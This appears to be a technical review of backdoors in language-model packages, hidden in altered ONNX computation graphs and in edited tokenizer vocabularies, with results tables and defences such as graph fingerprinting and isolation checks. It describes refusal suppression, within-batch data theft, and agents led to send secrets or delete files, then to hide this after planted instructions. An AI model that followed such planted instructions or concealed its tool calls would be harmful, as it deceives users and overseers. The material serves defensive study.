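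They report that in normal use, response time rose by 1.2 per cent, about 5 milliseconds on a baseline of 400, and ordinary answers looked the same as before. They give no benchmark scores for ordinary tasks. The altered graph passes the original values through when the trigger is absent, so quality should suffer only if the detector detects a trigger by mistake.

The 2025 pseudocode leaves some doubt on that point because, as printed, it activates the backdoor if any one token of the trigger phrase is present, whereas the 2024 detector required all of them. If a tokenizer split "ShadowLogic" into "Shadow" and "Logic", a question about shadows would be enough to turn off the model's refusals.

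The procedure leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the vector in a constant node of the ONNX graph, so a script that compares only the initializers would find no difference.

### An earlier design that adds noise

Miah and Bi (2024), in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, built a simpler payload. Their backdoor makes a text classifier guess by adding random noise to the numbers that pass between its layers. They describe this as changing the weights, but their formula adds the noise to a layer's output and leaves the stored weights alone:

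h′ = h + ε

Here ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution. If the input contains the trigger tokens, the standard deviation is more than 30, and the noise overwhelms the signal. Otherwise the standard deviation is close to 1, so the model receives a little noise even on ordinary inputs, unlike in the steering attack, where the addition effectively disappears.

The researchers built triggers of one to three words from "Mike", "Subsequently" and "are". They chose common words because human reviewers would find them less suspicious, although "are" on its own would set off the backdoor in a large share of English sentences. They also warn against using a trigger word that the tokenizer doesn't recognise. The tokenizer gives all unrecognised words the same "unknown" ID, so any of them would set off the noise during ordinary training and reduce the model's normal accuracy.

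In the first set of experiments, they added the noise to the final hidden states of BERT and DistilBERT, two older models that researchers often fine-tune for classification. The results for BERT show how the effect depends on the number of classes:

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy of the clean model | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger | Random guessing among equal classes |
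|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 6 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| AG News | 4 | 92.6% | 92.8% | 34.1% | 25% |
| Twitter Financial News | 20 | 87.4% | 86.2% | 9.3% | 5% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 2 | 93.4% | 94.0% | 54.4% | 50% |
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 90.7% | 90.9% | 60.9% | 50% |

With two classes, a guess is right about half the time, which limits the damage the backdoor can do, as Miah and Bi acknowledge. To confirm that the model was guessing, they ran it several times on the same input and measured how much the answers varied. By this measure, the trigger made BERT's answers random for every input in four datasets and for 98.6 per cent of inputs in IMDB. An engineer could test for the backdoor by looking for this variation, since an ordinary classifier gives the same answer each time.

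They also built a small transformer from scratch and added noise after the embedding layer, in the attention layers, at the output, or in all three places. The trigger again reduced accuracy sharply, but these results are weaker evidence. All but one of the AG News accuracies are multiples of one thirteenth, and the backdoored model scores exactly 100 per cent in two of the four designs, which suggests that the researchers computed them on very few examples.

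Filtering the input helped in some cases. A defence called Onion deletes words that make a sentence less predictable. With Onion in place, accuracy on triggered inputs was 81.8 per cent on the AG News dataset but only 44.7 per cent on Emotion. Another defence, BDDR, looks for words whose removal changes the model's output probabilities. It made almost no difference, because the output was already random.

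### Changing what an agent does

An AI agent is a language model that can call external tools, for example to fetch a web page or send an email. The model writes each call as structured text, and other software carries it out. In *Agentic ShadowLogic*, Divyanshu (2026) altered the ONNX graph of Microsoft's Phi-4 so that the graph changes these calls.

The added operations monitor the model's output and activate when it is about to write a web address inside a tool call, so nobody has to type a trigger phrase. They then force the model to write extra tokens that send the request through the attacker's server. The server records the request and passes it on to the intended site, so the user receives the correct page and sees nothing unusual in the model's reply. As in the earlier version, the graph stores its state between tokens in the key-value cache.

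The attacker's server can also change the page it returns. In a second demonstration, it added a hidden instruction for the model not to reveal the real address. When the user asked which address the model had fetched, the model gave the original one.

Divyanshu ran these demonstrations on one model and gives no success rate. His claim that the technique works on every tool-calling model with a computation graph is untested. The attack leaves evidence in two places. The altered address appears in the arguments of the tool call, where an engineer can find it if the application logs them. The replacement tokens are stored in the ONNX file as an initializer that a reference copy would not contain.

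### Which backdoors survive fine-tuning

When HiddenLayer introduced ShadowLogic, it claimed that such backdoors persist through fine-tuning. The company's *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024) repeats the claim, but neither the announcement nor the accompanying technical post reports a test. Ring and Divyanshu's *Persistent Backdoors* (2025), also published by HiddenLayer, reports one on a small image classifier that decides whether a picture contains a person.

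One backdoor written into the computation graph replaces an image classifier's answer with "no person" when a red square appears in the corner of the picture. For comparison, an ordinary backdoor was created by fine-tuning the same classifier on altered data, and both versions were then briefly fine-tuned on clean data.

| Version of the classifier | Accuracy on clean pictures | Trigger success |
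|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.77% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Ordinary backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Ordinary backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

Ring and Divyanshu write that fine-tuning more than halved the ordinary backdoor's success rate. It appears to have removed that backdoor entirely, since the rate after fine-tuning, 35.68 per cent, is slightly below the rate for the unmodified classifier, which has no backdoor. Fine-tuning could not have removed the graph backdoor, because that backdoor overwrites the final answer with fixed numbers whatever the weights have computed.

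In the other test, Miah and Bi fine-tuned backdoored text classifiers on new datasets, moving from AG News to another news collection, from Emotion to a financial emotion dataset, and from IMDB to SST-2. Accuracy on triggered inputs barely changed, while a backdoor planted through poisoned training data lost much of its effect. This test is the more relevant one for language models, although the classifiers are small by current standards and do not generate text.

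| Attack | Test of fine-tuning | Reason to expect survival |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in text classifiers, Miah and Bi | Three pairs of datasets | Strong noise disrupts the output whatever the weights are |
| Fixed answer in an image classifier, Ring and Divyanshu | One short run | The graph overwrites the answer |
| Refusal suppression in Phi-3 and Llama 3.2, Schulz and colleagues | None | The graph edit stays, but the vector may fit less well |
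| Steering in vision-language models, Briglia and colleagues | None | The detector stays, but the vector may fit less well |
| Altered tool calls in Phi-4, Divyanshu | None | The graph forces chosen tokens |

Schulz and colleagues say they didn't test fine-tuning, but consider it plausible that the backdoor would survive, based on the image classifier. Briglia and colleagues argue that their detector will not change because it has no trainable parameters, which is a good argument if the user keeps the same token IDs. But a steering vector works because a direction in the hidden states corresponds to refusal, or to BMW cars, in one particular set of weights. Light fine-tuning may leave that direction almost unchanged, whereas extensive training could move it, weakening or changing the vector's effect. After retraining from scratch, which some image backdoors survive, the direction would have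 no particular meaning.

Some trigger detectors also depend on the model's weights. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), which studies backdoors that leak data between users in the same batch, describes a detector that recognises a trigger phrase by summing numbers from the start of a key-value cache entry and comparing the sum with a stored constant. The attacker obtains the constant by running the phrase through the model. If fine-tuning changes the weights that produce those numbers, the sum may no longer match.

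HiddenLayer sells ModelScanner, and both Ring and Divyanshu's post and Divyanshu's solo post end by recommending it for detecting these backdoors. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the claim that the backdoors are durable. Its published results support the claim for a payload that overwrites an image model's output. Divyanshu's 2026 post extends the claim to Phi-4 by referring to the earlier work.

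### Which conversions keep the graph

Ring and Divyanshu also wrote the backdoor into the classifier's PyTorch definition, exported the model to ONNX, and converted that file to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for fast inference. The backdoor worked in every format. Each conversion translates the operations in the existing graph, including those added for the backdoor. Tools that simplify a graph would normally keep the added operations too, because such tools remove operations that are unused or always give the same result, whereas a trigger detector's output is used and varies with the input.

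Conversion to GGUF works differently, because a GGUF file contains no graph. According to the llama.cpp developer guide, the converter reads the model's configuration, tokenizer, and tensor names and contents. A branch that an attacker added to the original Python code would therefore be missing when llama.cpp runs the converted model. Even if the converter accepted the stored steering vector, llama.cpp's standard graph would have no operation that used it.

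None of these researchers tested that conversion, so this conclusion rests on how the software works. It also assumes that the engine is genuine. Briglia and colleagues point out that an attacker can publish a modified copy of a model library and claim it is faster, and someone could do the same with an inference engine. Rebuilding the graph also doesn't remove tampering elsewhere in the package, because the converter carries over the tokenizer and the weights, including any backdoor in them.

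A backdoor in someone else's ONNX export does not affect an engineer who loads the publisher's safetensors weights with the standard code for that architecture, because the loading library builds its own graph. Developers usually train in PyTorch and export to ONNX for deployment, so how long a backdoor lasts depends on the stage at which the attacker adds it. A backdoor in the PyTorch code is present during fine-tuning and passes into every later export. An attacker who edits only the exported file has to repeat the edit each time the developer exports a new version.

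An attacker who controls the export tool can automate that step. Childress and colleagues cite reports from the security company Protect AI about ONNX and TensorFlow files that acquired hidden trigger branches only during export. An engineer could then inspect the PyTorch code and weights, find both clean, and still deploy a backdoored file.

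## Inspecting an architecture for hidden components

An export tool or compiler can add a backdoor, so reviewers should inspect the graph that will run. Langford and colleagues advise checking it after all optimisations. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, a demonstration attack that inserts its trigger detector during compilation without changing the source code.

The engineer exports the graph, compares it node by node with a graph built from the publisher's code, and explains every difference. The engineer also traces every path from the raw input to the later layers.

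### Building and comparing the two graphs

An ONNX file already contains the model's graph, but for a repository with Python code, the engineer has to export one. Some exporters work by tracing, which means they run the model on an example input and record the operations it performs. If the Python code has an `if` statement that checks for a trigger, tracing with an ordinary input records only the ordinary branch. The exported graph then omits the backdoor, which remains in the Python code, so the engineer should deploy the graph rather than the code. Exporting also runs the repository's code, so the engineer should do it on an isolated machine.

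The reference graph comes from the publisher's own code and weights rather than a generic version of the same architecture, because implementations differ even without tampering. Langford and colleagues note that the ResNet18 in PyTorch's official collection matches neither the original paper nor a popular community version.

A list of a model's modules can miss hidden components that its computation graph would show. Langford and colleagues built a small network whose logic gates override its output, yet PyTorch's list of its modules looks normal. The drawing tool torchviz shows only components with parameters, so its diagrams omit most architectural backdoors.

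Exporters generate node names automatically, so the comparison has to match nodes by what they compute. One way is to give each node a fingerprint:

h(node) = H(operator, operator version, settings, h(input 1), …, h(input n))

H is a cryptographic hash. For a stored tensor, h is the digest of its contents, and for an input to the graph, h is the digest of the input's name and type. Each node's fingerprint includes those of its inputs, so an output's fingerprint covers every operation that leads to it. If the fingerprints of all the outputs match, including the updated key-value cache, the two graphs apply the same operations to the same numbers. Before computing fingerprints, the engineer must expand any functions the file defines and include the smaller graphs inside loops and conditional branches.

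If an output doesn't match, the engineer works back to the earliest nodes that differ. One early difference changes every later fingerprint, so once the engineer has explained it, they mark the two nodes as equivalent and continue from there.

Childress and colleagues warn that static inspection often misses obfuscated or deeply interleaved logic. This is a serious problem for an engineer who examines a graph without a reference. If the engineer compares the graph with an exact reference, an added operation still appears in the list of differences even when it is disguised, although the engineer may mistake it for a harmless change.

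### Differences that honest tools create

Two honest exports of the same model can have thousands of different nodes. The usual causes are the export version, operator fusion and quantization.

| Cause | Change to the graph | How to normalise it |
|---|---|---|
| Export version | One version writes layer normalization as a single operator, another as several simpler ones | Export the reference with the same tool, version and settings |
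| Operator fusion | An optimiser replaces a group of nodes with one faster operator | Run the same optimiser on the reference, or expand the fused operator |
| Quantization | Extra nodes convert between integers and ordinary numbers, and the stored weights change | Quantize the reference the same way, or set the conversion nodes aside and compare the rest |

An ONNX file records the tool and operator version used to produce it. An attacker can falsify this record, but doing so would only make the two graphs differ.

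Legitimate tools usually apply a rule throughout a model. If an optimiser fuses the attention operations in a model with 32 identical layers, the same difference should appear 32 times. A steering vector added after one layer appears once, so the engineer should look at isolated differences first. But an attacker could repeat an addition in every layer, so repetition doesn't prove that a difference is harmless.

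Running both graphs on the same prompts can confirm that a fused operator gives the same results as the nodes it replaced, but it can't show that an extra branch is harmless, because a dormant backdoor would pass the same test. Any node that remains after normalisation must be explained by the known behaviour of the export tool or optimiser.

### Tracing paths from the input

An inspector can also trace paths without a reference. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that an architectural backdoor needs a link between the input and the output, so the inspector looks for such links. In an ordinary language model, the token IDs go to the embedding lookup, which replaces each ID with a list of numbers. Some models also use the IDs to work out which positions are padding. Any other operation that reads the IDs needs an explanation.

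Langford and colleagues argue that the defender can limit the search to data the attacker can interpret without knowing the weights, such as the raw input, the final output and embeddings that never change during training. This makes sense if the user will train the model from scratch. But a redistributor who alters a finished model has the weights and can run the model to learn what any hidden state looks like when the trigger is present. The defender then also has to trace the key-value cache and the side branches of every layer.

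Unusual paths also occur in models without backdoors. Langford and colleagues say that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor.

### What people find by reading the code

Langford and colleagues tested whether people could spot backdoors in Python model definitions. They recruited 11 participants from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates. Childress and colleagues call the participants "professional reviewers", which overstates their experience.

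In the first part, participants saw two architectures, had a minute to review each, and chose the one they preferred. They chose the backdoored model in 12 of the 36 comparisons that included one, or 33 per cent. This figure is weak evidence about backdoors, because each pair contained two different architectures, such as AlexNet and ResNet. Participants mostly gave simplicity, coding style and familiarity as their reasons.

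The researchers then told participants that the code might contain a backdoor and gave them two minutes with each network. Participants found the backdoor in 37 per cent of 30 viewings. The results for individual networks add up to 11 successes, although the paper gives the total as 10. Eight of the 11 came from two networks, ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2. Participants succeeded in only three of 19 viewings of the other four networks. In one of those four networks, SwinTransformer, the attackers had replaced some of the variables named "x" with identical-looking letters from other alphabets. The code editor displayed a warning about these letters, but only one of six participants found the backdoor.

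Participants also suspected harmless code in 10 of 25 viewings of clean networks. They most often suspected a standard passage that downloads pretrained weights. Langford and colleagues describe the results as anecdotal because the sample was small.

Briglia and colleagues repeated the trial in 2026 with 14 practitioners, three of them from industry. Each participant compared a clean and a backdoored version of the same file, which makes the preferences easier to interpret. Eight preferred the backdoored version of Qwen3-VL, and ten preferred the backdoored version of BLIP. Participants had 15 minutes to review four files, then received a warning and five more minutes. After the warning, one person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL and nobody found the one in BLIP. The added code made up only 1 to 1.5 per cent of each backdoored file. A real reviewer would also have to find the right files,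 which the researchers had already picked out. Running a diff against the publisher's file would have listed the added lines immediately.

Langford and colleagues also gave the six backdoored networks to two chatbots in January 2024 and concluded that language models outperform humans, but only the results from Google's Bard support this. When asked whether anything looked suspicious, Bard identified half of the backdoors and gave useful hints about the rest, though it also flagged five harmless components in a clean ResNet. GPT-3.5 found almost nothing and suggested that the substituted letters might be a typo. Both chatbots are long out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current models can find.

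### An attack on users who share a batch

A server usually runs a model on a batch of requests from several users at once to make better use of the hardware. Each request has its own row in the batch, and the rows should never affect one another. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler and colleagues altered ONNX graphs to break this separation.

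The researchers describe three attacks, each of which begins when the attacker sends a request containing the trigger. In the "get" attack, the graph copies the victim's output into the attacker's row, so the attacker receives the victim's answer. The "set" attack copies in the opposite direction, giving the victim an answer the attacker controls. Both work every time the trigger fires, but neither reveals the victim's prompt. For the "steer" attack, the researchers fine-tuned one layer to produce a chosen kind of answer and stored the change in its weights. The graph applies this change to the victim's request when the trigger is present. The attack can make the model repeat the victim's prompt in its answer, which exposes the prompt to an attacker who can read that answer.

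The researchers tested steering on three models, with 100 random texts for each goal. The table gives the success rate for the best choice of layers they tried, with the unmodified model's rate in brackets. They tried two forms of answer to make a model repeat the prompt, and the table shows the more successful one for each model.

| Goal | Gemma-2B | Qwen2-VL-2B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's prompt | 93% (8%) | 100% (6%) | 99% (5%) |
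| Refuse the request | 100% (0%) | 100% (29%) | 100% (11%) |
| Threaten to report the user | 99% (2%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Results at other layers were sometimes far worse, but an attacker can test every layer before publishing the file. Stealing from a particular person is difficult because the attacker can't choose who shares a batch, but stealing from whoever is in it is much easier.

For Gemma-2B, the get and set attacks together added 19 operators to a graph of more than 4,000 and about 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. A person reading the graph would probably miss the added operators.

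### Proving that requests stay separate

To detect these attacks, Küchler and colleagues wrote the Batch Isolation Checker, which tests whether each user's output depends only on that user's input. It numbers the users in a batch and attaches a label to every value in the graph. The label records the lowest and highest numbers of the users whose data may have influenced the value. When an operation combines two values, the checker combines their labels:

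(a₁, b₁) ⋆ (a₂, b₂) = (min(a₁, a₂), max(b₁, b₂))

A value from user 1 starts with the label (1, 1). A model weight belongs to no user, so its label is (+∞, −∞). Multiplying the two gives (1, 1), because the result still depends only on user 1. Adding a value from user 2 gives (1, 2), and the unequal numbers show that data from different users have mixed. Later operations can't make the numbers equal again, because the first is a minimum, which never rises, and the second is a maximum, which never falls. With three users, the label (1, 3) doesn't show whether user 2 also contributed, but this doesn't affect the check, since any mixing breaks the rule.

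Each type of operator has its own rule for labels. An operation on a single value keeps that value's label, a matrix multiplication combines the labels of all the values that contribute to each result, and a reshaping operation moves the labels along with the data. In the get attack, the attacker's output may come from either the attacker's row or the victim's, depending on the trigger. The rule must cover both cases, so the output gets a mixed label and the model fails the check, even if the trigger is unknown.

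If every output has the expected label, no input of the tested size can make one user's data affect another's output. A search for suspicious structure can't give this guarantee, because "suspicious" has no exact definition, and finding nothing may only mean that the search didn't cover the right pattern. The checker can still raise false alarms. If a graph adds a number from user 2 to user 1's result and then subtracts it, nothing leaks, but the label stays mixed.

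The researchers ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from 519 repositories on Hugging Face. It proved that 361 keep users separate and found leaks in 269. It reached neither result for the other 1,050. A file could drop out before the final check if, for example, the researchers couldn't fix its tensor sizes or the checker had no rule for one of its operators. Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on an ordinary server without a graphics card.

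The 269 leaks appear to be accidents. All come from DynamicQuantizeLinear, an operator that converts numbers to eight-bit integers while the model runs. It sets the scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's data can change how the operator rounds another's. The researchers think this would be hard to exploit. Comparing such a graph with an honest publisher's quantized graph would show no difference, because both contain the operator.

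Each proof covers one fixed set of input sizes. A backdoor could stay inactive at those sizes and activate at another, so the engineer has to check every size the server will use. The proof also assumes that the server separates requests correctly and that the compiler translates the graph faithfully. It doesn't cover leaks through timing.

### Properties that a check can state

The same approach could prove other properties that can be stated in terms of which data may reach which output. For example, it could prove that token IDs affect the output only through the embedding lookup. An engineer would remove the lookup from the graph and check whether any path still leads from the IDs to an output, apart from known uses such as padding. This test would expose the token detector of Briglia and colleagues, which reads the IDs directly, but would miss a detector that reads the embeddings or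 the key-value cache.

An inspector can also check that the graph adds no randomness. The Batch Isolation Checker already marks values that come from random operators, and a rule forbidding such values in the output would catch Miah and Bi's noise backdoor.

A third is that the output at each position in a text depends only on that position and earlier ones. The labels could number positions instead of users. But many models compute attention between all positions and then use a mask to cancel the later ones, so a checker would need a special rule for masks to avoid rejecting almost every untampered model.

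The property "no hidden trigger" is much harder to define. Most of the backdoors in this field use a person's input to change that same person's output, which a normal model also does. One word, such as "not", can completely change the answer of a model with no backdoor. To separate a trigger from an ordinary word, the check would need a definition of the correct behaviour for every possible input, and nobody has one for a general chatbot.

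Formal verification tools such as Reluplex and Marabou avoid this problem by checking a narrower property. According to Childress and colleagues, they can prove that no very small change to a given input activates a hidden branch. This suits images, where a small change to the pixels has a clear meaning. It doesn't rule out a trigger that looks very different from the tested input, and it takes a lot of computation for large models.

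### Scanner rules and other defences

Many of the other defences that Childress and colleagues survey were designed for backdoors in weights or training data. Fine-pruning removes neurons that rarely activate on clean inputs, but an architectural backdoor may have no such neurons. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that forces a particular answer, and works less well on triggers made of several parts. DeBackdoor tests many candidate triggers using less than 1 per cent of the training data, and its developers report near-perfect detection. Childress and colleagues point out that public benchmarks contain few architectural backdoors, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a defence can detect this kind of backdoor.

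Langford and colleagues suggest banning long chains of operations that have no weights, with exceptions for known legitimate chains. They also tried adding small trainable layers before and after an image classifier, so that the trigger reaches the backdoor in a distorted form. This disrupted their backdoors and slightly reduced accuracy, but the backdoors remained in the graph.

Briglia and colleagues built a detector that monitors the model while it runs. It measures how similar the hidden states are from one layer to the next and flags requests that differ from a sample of clean ones, since adding a steering vector causes a sudden change. On Qwen3-VL it flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 2.6 per cent of clean ones. On BLIP it flagged 92.4 per cent of triggered prompts and 9.93 per cent of clean ones. If one request in 10,000 contained the trigger, the Qwen3-VL detector would raise about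 260 false alarms for each real one. An engineer can investigate an alarm by removing one word at a time to see which word caused it. On Qwen3-VL this identified the trigger in 499 of 500 cases. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could spread the steering over several layers to make the change less abrupt.

Scanners look for known patterns in the model file. Protect AI's Guardian has one rule for architectural backdoors in ONNX files and another for TensorFlow. Such rules take little enough compute to run on every upload, but attackers can write the same logic in many ways. Langford and colleagues found thousands of ways to build a single logic gate and concluded that a list of forbidden constructions could never be complete.

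In their survey, Childress and colleagues report that Guardian scanned 4.47 million model versions and raised 352,000 findings across 51,700 models. Those findings appear to cover every kind of problem the scanner looks for, not just architectural backdoors. In one passage, they call the backdoors Guardian flagged the first confirmed examples in public repositories, but in another they call them only suspicious, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them. Guardian labels one of the flagged files, SoccerTwos.onnx, as suspicious. An engineer who gets such a warning can export the same model from its original code and check whether the flagged branch is there too.

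## Checking the tokenizer

Comparing computation graphs can't show whether token IDs stand for the right text, because the comparison starts from the IDs. The tokenizer converts the user's text into IDs and the model's output IDs back into text. Someone who edits it can therefore change the words in the model's input or in the output the user sees.

### The parts of a tokenizer

In a safetensors repository, `tokenizer.json` usually holds the whole tokenizer. Text passes through four steps, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*. The normalizer cleans up the raw text, for example by lowercasing it. The pre-tokenizer splits it into words. The "model", as the documentation calls it although it isn't a neural network, splits each word into subwords and looks up their IDs. The post-processor adds any start and end markers the language model needs. To turn output IDs back into text, a decoder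 joins their strings and restores the spaces.

Many language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to an ordered list of merge rules. If the rules are l+o, lo+w, e+r and low+er, in that order, the word "lower" becomes one token. If someone deletes the last rule, it becomes two tokens, "low" and "er", with different IDs.

Added tokens are in a separate list. Most are markers, such as the one that opens a user's turn, and the tokenizer looks for them before it applies the merge rules. Each has several flags, including "special", which identifies control tokens. Software often removes control tokens from an answer before displaying it.

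| Part | In `tokenizer.json` | In a GGUF file | What an edit can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, which pairs strings with IDs | `model.vocab` | `tokenizer.ggml.tokens` | Input and output |
| Merge rules | `model.merges` | `tokenizer.ggml.merges` | Input |
| Added tokens | `added_tokens` | entries in `tokenizer.ggml.tokens`, with their types in `tokenizer.ggml.token_type` | Input and output |
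| Normalizer | `normalizer` | mostly code in the inference engine | Input |
| Decoder | `decoder` | code in the inference engine | Output |

As with chat templates, a package may contain several copies of this information, and the engineer has to check the one the software loads. A repository may also include `vocab.json` and `merges.txt`, and a GGUF file may include the original tokenizer under `tokenizer.huggingface.json`. The chat template is often stored beside the tokenizer and needs its own check.

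### Changing what the model receives

*Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as the first backdoor attack on language models that needs no training. The attacker downloads a model, edits the tokenizer's vocabulary and publishes the result. The trigger is an ordinary word, such as "good" or a politician's name.

In the substitution attack, the attacker swaps the IDs of a trigger word and another word. For example, swapping "good" with a negative word makes a sentiment classifier treat praise as criticism. When there are several triggers, the attacker uses an algorithm that finds words near the triggers' antonym and pairs them with the triggers so that the total distance between their embeddings is as large as possible. Random pairing might swap a trigger with a near-synonym, which would have little effect.

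The insertion attack keeps the trigger and puts another word next to it. BERT's tokenizer normally encodes "Obama" as a single token. The attacker makes the tokenizer split the name into two pieces, then gives one piece the inserted word's ID and the other the name's original ID. The model then receives "good obama" when the user types "Obama". The attack doesn't work on "U.S.", because the tokenizer already splits it into single characters.

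Huang and colleagues tested both attacks on three tasks. The last two columns show how many points the models lost on clean test data, using each task's usual score on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Models | Substitution success | Insertion success | Largest loss, substitution | Largest loss, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | 78% to 87% | 70% to 97% | 1.2 | 4.5 |
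| Finding names in text | BERT, GPT-2, ALBERT | 100% | 80% to 92% | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| English to German translation | BERT2BERT, mBART50, T5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The translation models showed no loss in performance because the researchers tested them on sentences without the target names. Elsewhere, insertion caused larger losses than substitution, and the losses generally grew as the researchers inserted more words. The new word pieces can also appear when the tokenizer splits unrelated words. A swap changes the meaning of both words, not just the trigger.

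The success rates on SST-2, one of the two sentiment datasets, are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the researchers had only 32 trigger sentences. The models are old, and none is a modern chatbot. But the attack only requires that the model look up text in a table, which current language models also do.

In 2024, NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* warned that AutoTokenizer, Hugging Face's standard loader, doesn't enforce the rule that each string in a vocabulary should have its own ID. In NVIDIA's example, an attacker gives "deny" the ID that belongs to "allow", so an instruction to deny all unauthorized users reaches the model as an instruction to allow them. This edit leaves both words with the same ID and the original ID for "deny" unused, so checking the vocabulary for duplicate and missing IDs would find it.

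### Why a round trip finds nothing

A common test of a tokenizer is to encode some text, decode the result and check that it matches the original. An attacker can pass this test by swapping two IDs instead of duplicating one.

In the BERT tokenizer that NVIDIA used, "deny" has the ID 9772 and "allow" has 3499. The IDs 101 and 102 mark the start and end of the text, and the decoder can leave them out.

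| Step | Publisher's tokenizer | Tokenizer with the two IDs swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Text the user types | deny all unauthorized users | deny all unauthorized users |
| Token IDs | 101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 | 101, 3499, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 |
| Meaning the model learned for those IDs | deny all unauthorized users | allow all unauthorized users |
| Text after decoding | deny all unauthorized users | deny all unauthorized users |

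The test passes, but the model receives the opposite instruction. The decoder uses the same altered table as the encoder, so the second error cancels the first. The same happens with any rearrangement of IDs. If π is the rearrangement, then for any text s:

encode′(s) = π(encode(s))

decode′(x) = decode(π⁻¹(x))

decode′(encode′(s)) = decode(π⁻¹(π(encode(s)))) = decode(encode(s))

The altered tokenizer therefore gives the same round-trip result as the original on every text, so testing more sentences this way won't reveal the change. Asking a chatbot to repeat the sentence won't reveal it either, because the model receives 3499 and repeats 3499, which the tokenizer displays as "deny".

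### Changing what a user or a tool receives

The same table can corrupt an answer that the model computed correctly. In NVIDIA's example, the model outputs the token for "deny" but the tokenizer prints "allow". The consequences are more serious if other software acts on the text, as when an AI agent calls a tool.

*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, HiddenLayer, May 2026) demonstrated this on Microsoft's Phi-4. Each of its three attacks changes one string in `tokenizer.json`.

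| Token ID | Original string | Purpose of the replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1684 | `://` | Insert the address of the attacker's server | Web requests pass through that server |
| 3973 | `ls`, a command that lists files | Substitute a command that deletes a file | The tool deletes the file |
| 60 | `]`, which ends a list of tool calls | Add another call before the end of the list | The agent makes an extra call that nobody requested |

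In one version of the third attack, the extra call sent the agent's environment variables, including passwords and access keys, to the attacker's server. The server's reply contained an instruction never to mention the call, and the model followed it. Divyanshu had previously redirected web requests by editing Phi-4's computation graph, but changing one string in a text file is much easier.

Agent software usually adds the model's earlier messages to the next prompt as text, so an altered output can also become part of the model's input. In the second demonstration, the model originally generated the harmless command, then generated a report that it had run the deletion command.

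These are demonstrations, and Divyanshu gives no success rates. A replacement takes effect every time the model outputs the chosen ID, but the model may write the same characters with other tokens, such as the version of a word that follows a space. The replacement would also appear where the attacker doesn't want it. A closing bracket, for example, is common in code, so a user who asked for a short program might see the attacker's text in the answer. Divyanshu doesn't say how often this happened.

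He says the attack also works on GGUF files through `tokenizer.ggml.tokens`, but describes no test. The claim is plausible because llama.cpp uses that field to convert IDs to text. He also points out that fine-tuning doesn't regenerate the vocabulary, so an altered string remains in later versions of the model.

A round-trip test can miss these edits too. If the edited vocabulary has no entry for `://`, the tokenizer may build it from smaller pieces, such as a colon and two slashes. Those pieces decode correctly, so the test passes without using ID 1684.

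NVIDIA warns that logs of text alone may not show what went wrong. If the application also records the output IDs, an engineer can detect this attack by decoding them with a trusted tokenizer and checking whether the result differs from the text that the tool received.

### Comparing the full table

The reliable check is to compare every entry with a reference copy from the original publisher. For each ID, the engineer looks up the string in both tables and lists any difference. The BERT tokenizer has 30,522 entries, and the swap of "deny" and "allow" produces two differences:

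| ID | String in the reference copy | String in the package |
|---|---|---|
| 3499 | allow | deny |
| 9772 | deny | allow |

The same comparison finds Divyanshu's edits, each of which changes the string for one ID. It has to include IDs that appear in only one table, and it should compare the strings' bytes, because letters from different alphabets can look the same.

Besides the vocabulary, the engineer compares the merge rules in order, the added tokens with all their flags, and the settings of the normalizer, pre-tokenizer, post-processor and decoder. An edited normalizer could replace one word with another before the vocabulary lookup, and the table of IDs would still match. Hugging Face's *The tokenization pipeline* notes that a developer can change the post-processor without retraining the tokenizer, unlike the normalizer or pre-tokenizer. A redistributor who only compresses a model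 has no good reason to change the normalizer or pre-tokenizer.

If `tokenizer.json` has the same digest as the publisher's file, the engineer can skip comparing it in detail. A different digest may be harmless. For example, older versions of Hugging Face's tokenizer library wrote each merge rule as one string, with the two parts separated by a space, while newer versions write a pair of strings. Opening an older file and saving it with a newer version can therefore change thousands of lines without changing how the tokenizer works.

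To check a GGUF file, the engineer can convert the publisher's model with the same version of the conversion tool and compare the tokenizer fields in the two files. This avoids false alarms from the converter, which may add placeholder strings for unused IDs. The comparison doesn't cover the normalizer and decoder code in the inference engine, so the engine has to come from a trusted source.

The engineer should also compare the tokenizer the application has loaded, because an attacker may replace the file after the first check. NVIDIA adds that an attacker can point the software to a different cache.

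A malicious publisher's reference copy would contain the same edit. But according to NVIDIA, hundreds of models can share one tokenizer, so the engineer may find the original table in another publisher's model from the same family.

### Drift and damaged merge rules

Some differences are mistakes rather than attacks. Verma and Zhang's *When Tokenizers Drift*, published by the security company Trend Micro, describes engineers who copy a tokenizer from another project or download the latest version without checking it. The model still runs, so the mistake may go unnoticed for some time.

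Verma and Zhang altered the merge rules of five small models, including GPT-2, without changing the weights. They then tokenized a few English, Hindi and Chinese sentences. Tokens per character rose by 100 to 128 per cent, depending on the model. With the altered rules, a tokenizer may split a common word into single letters, and "New York City!" can go from four tokens to 14.

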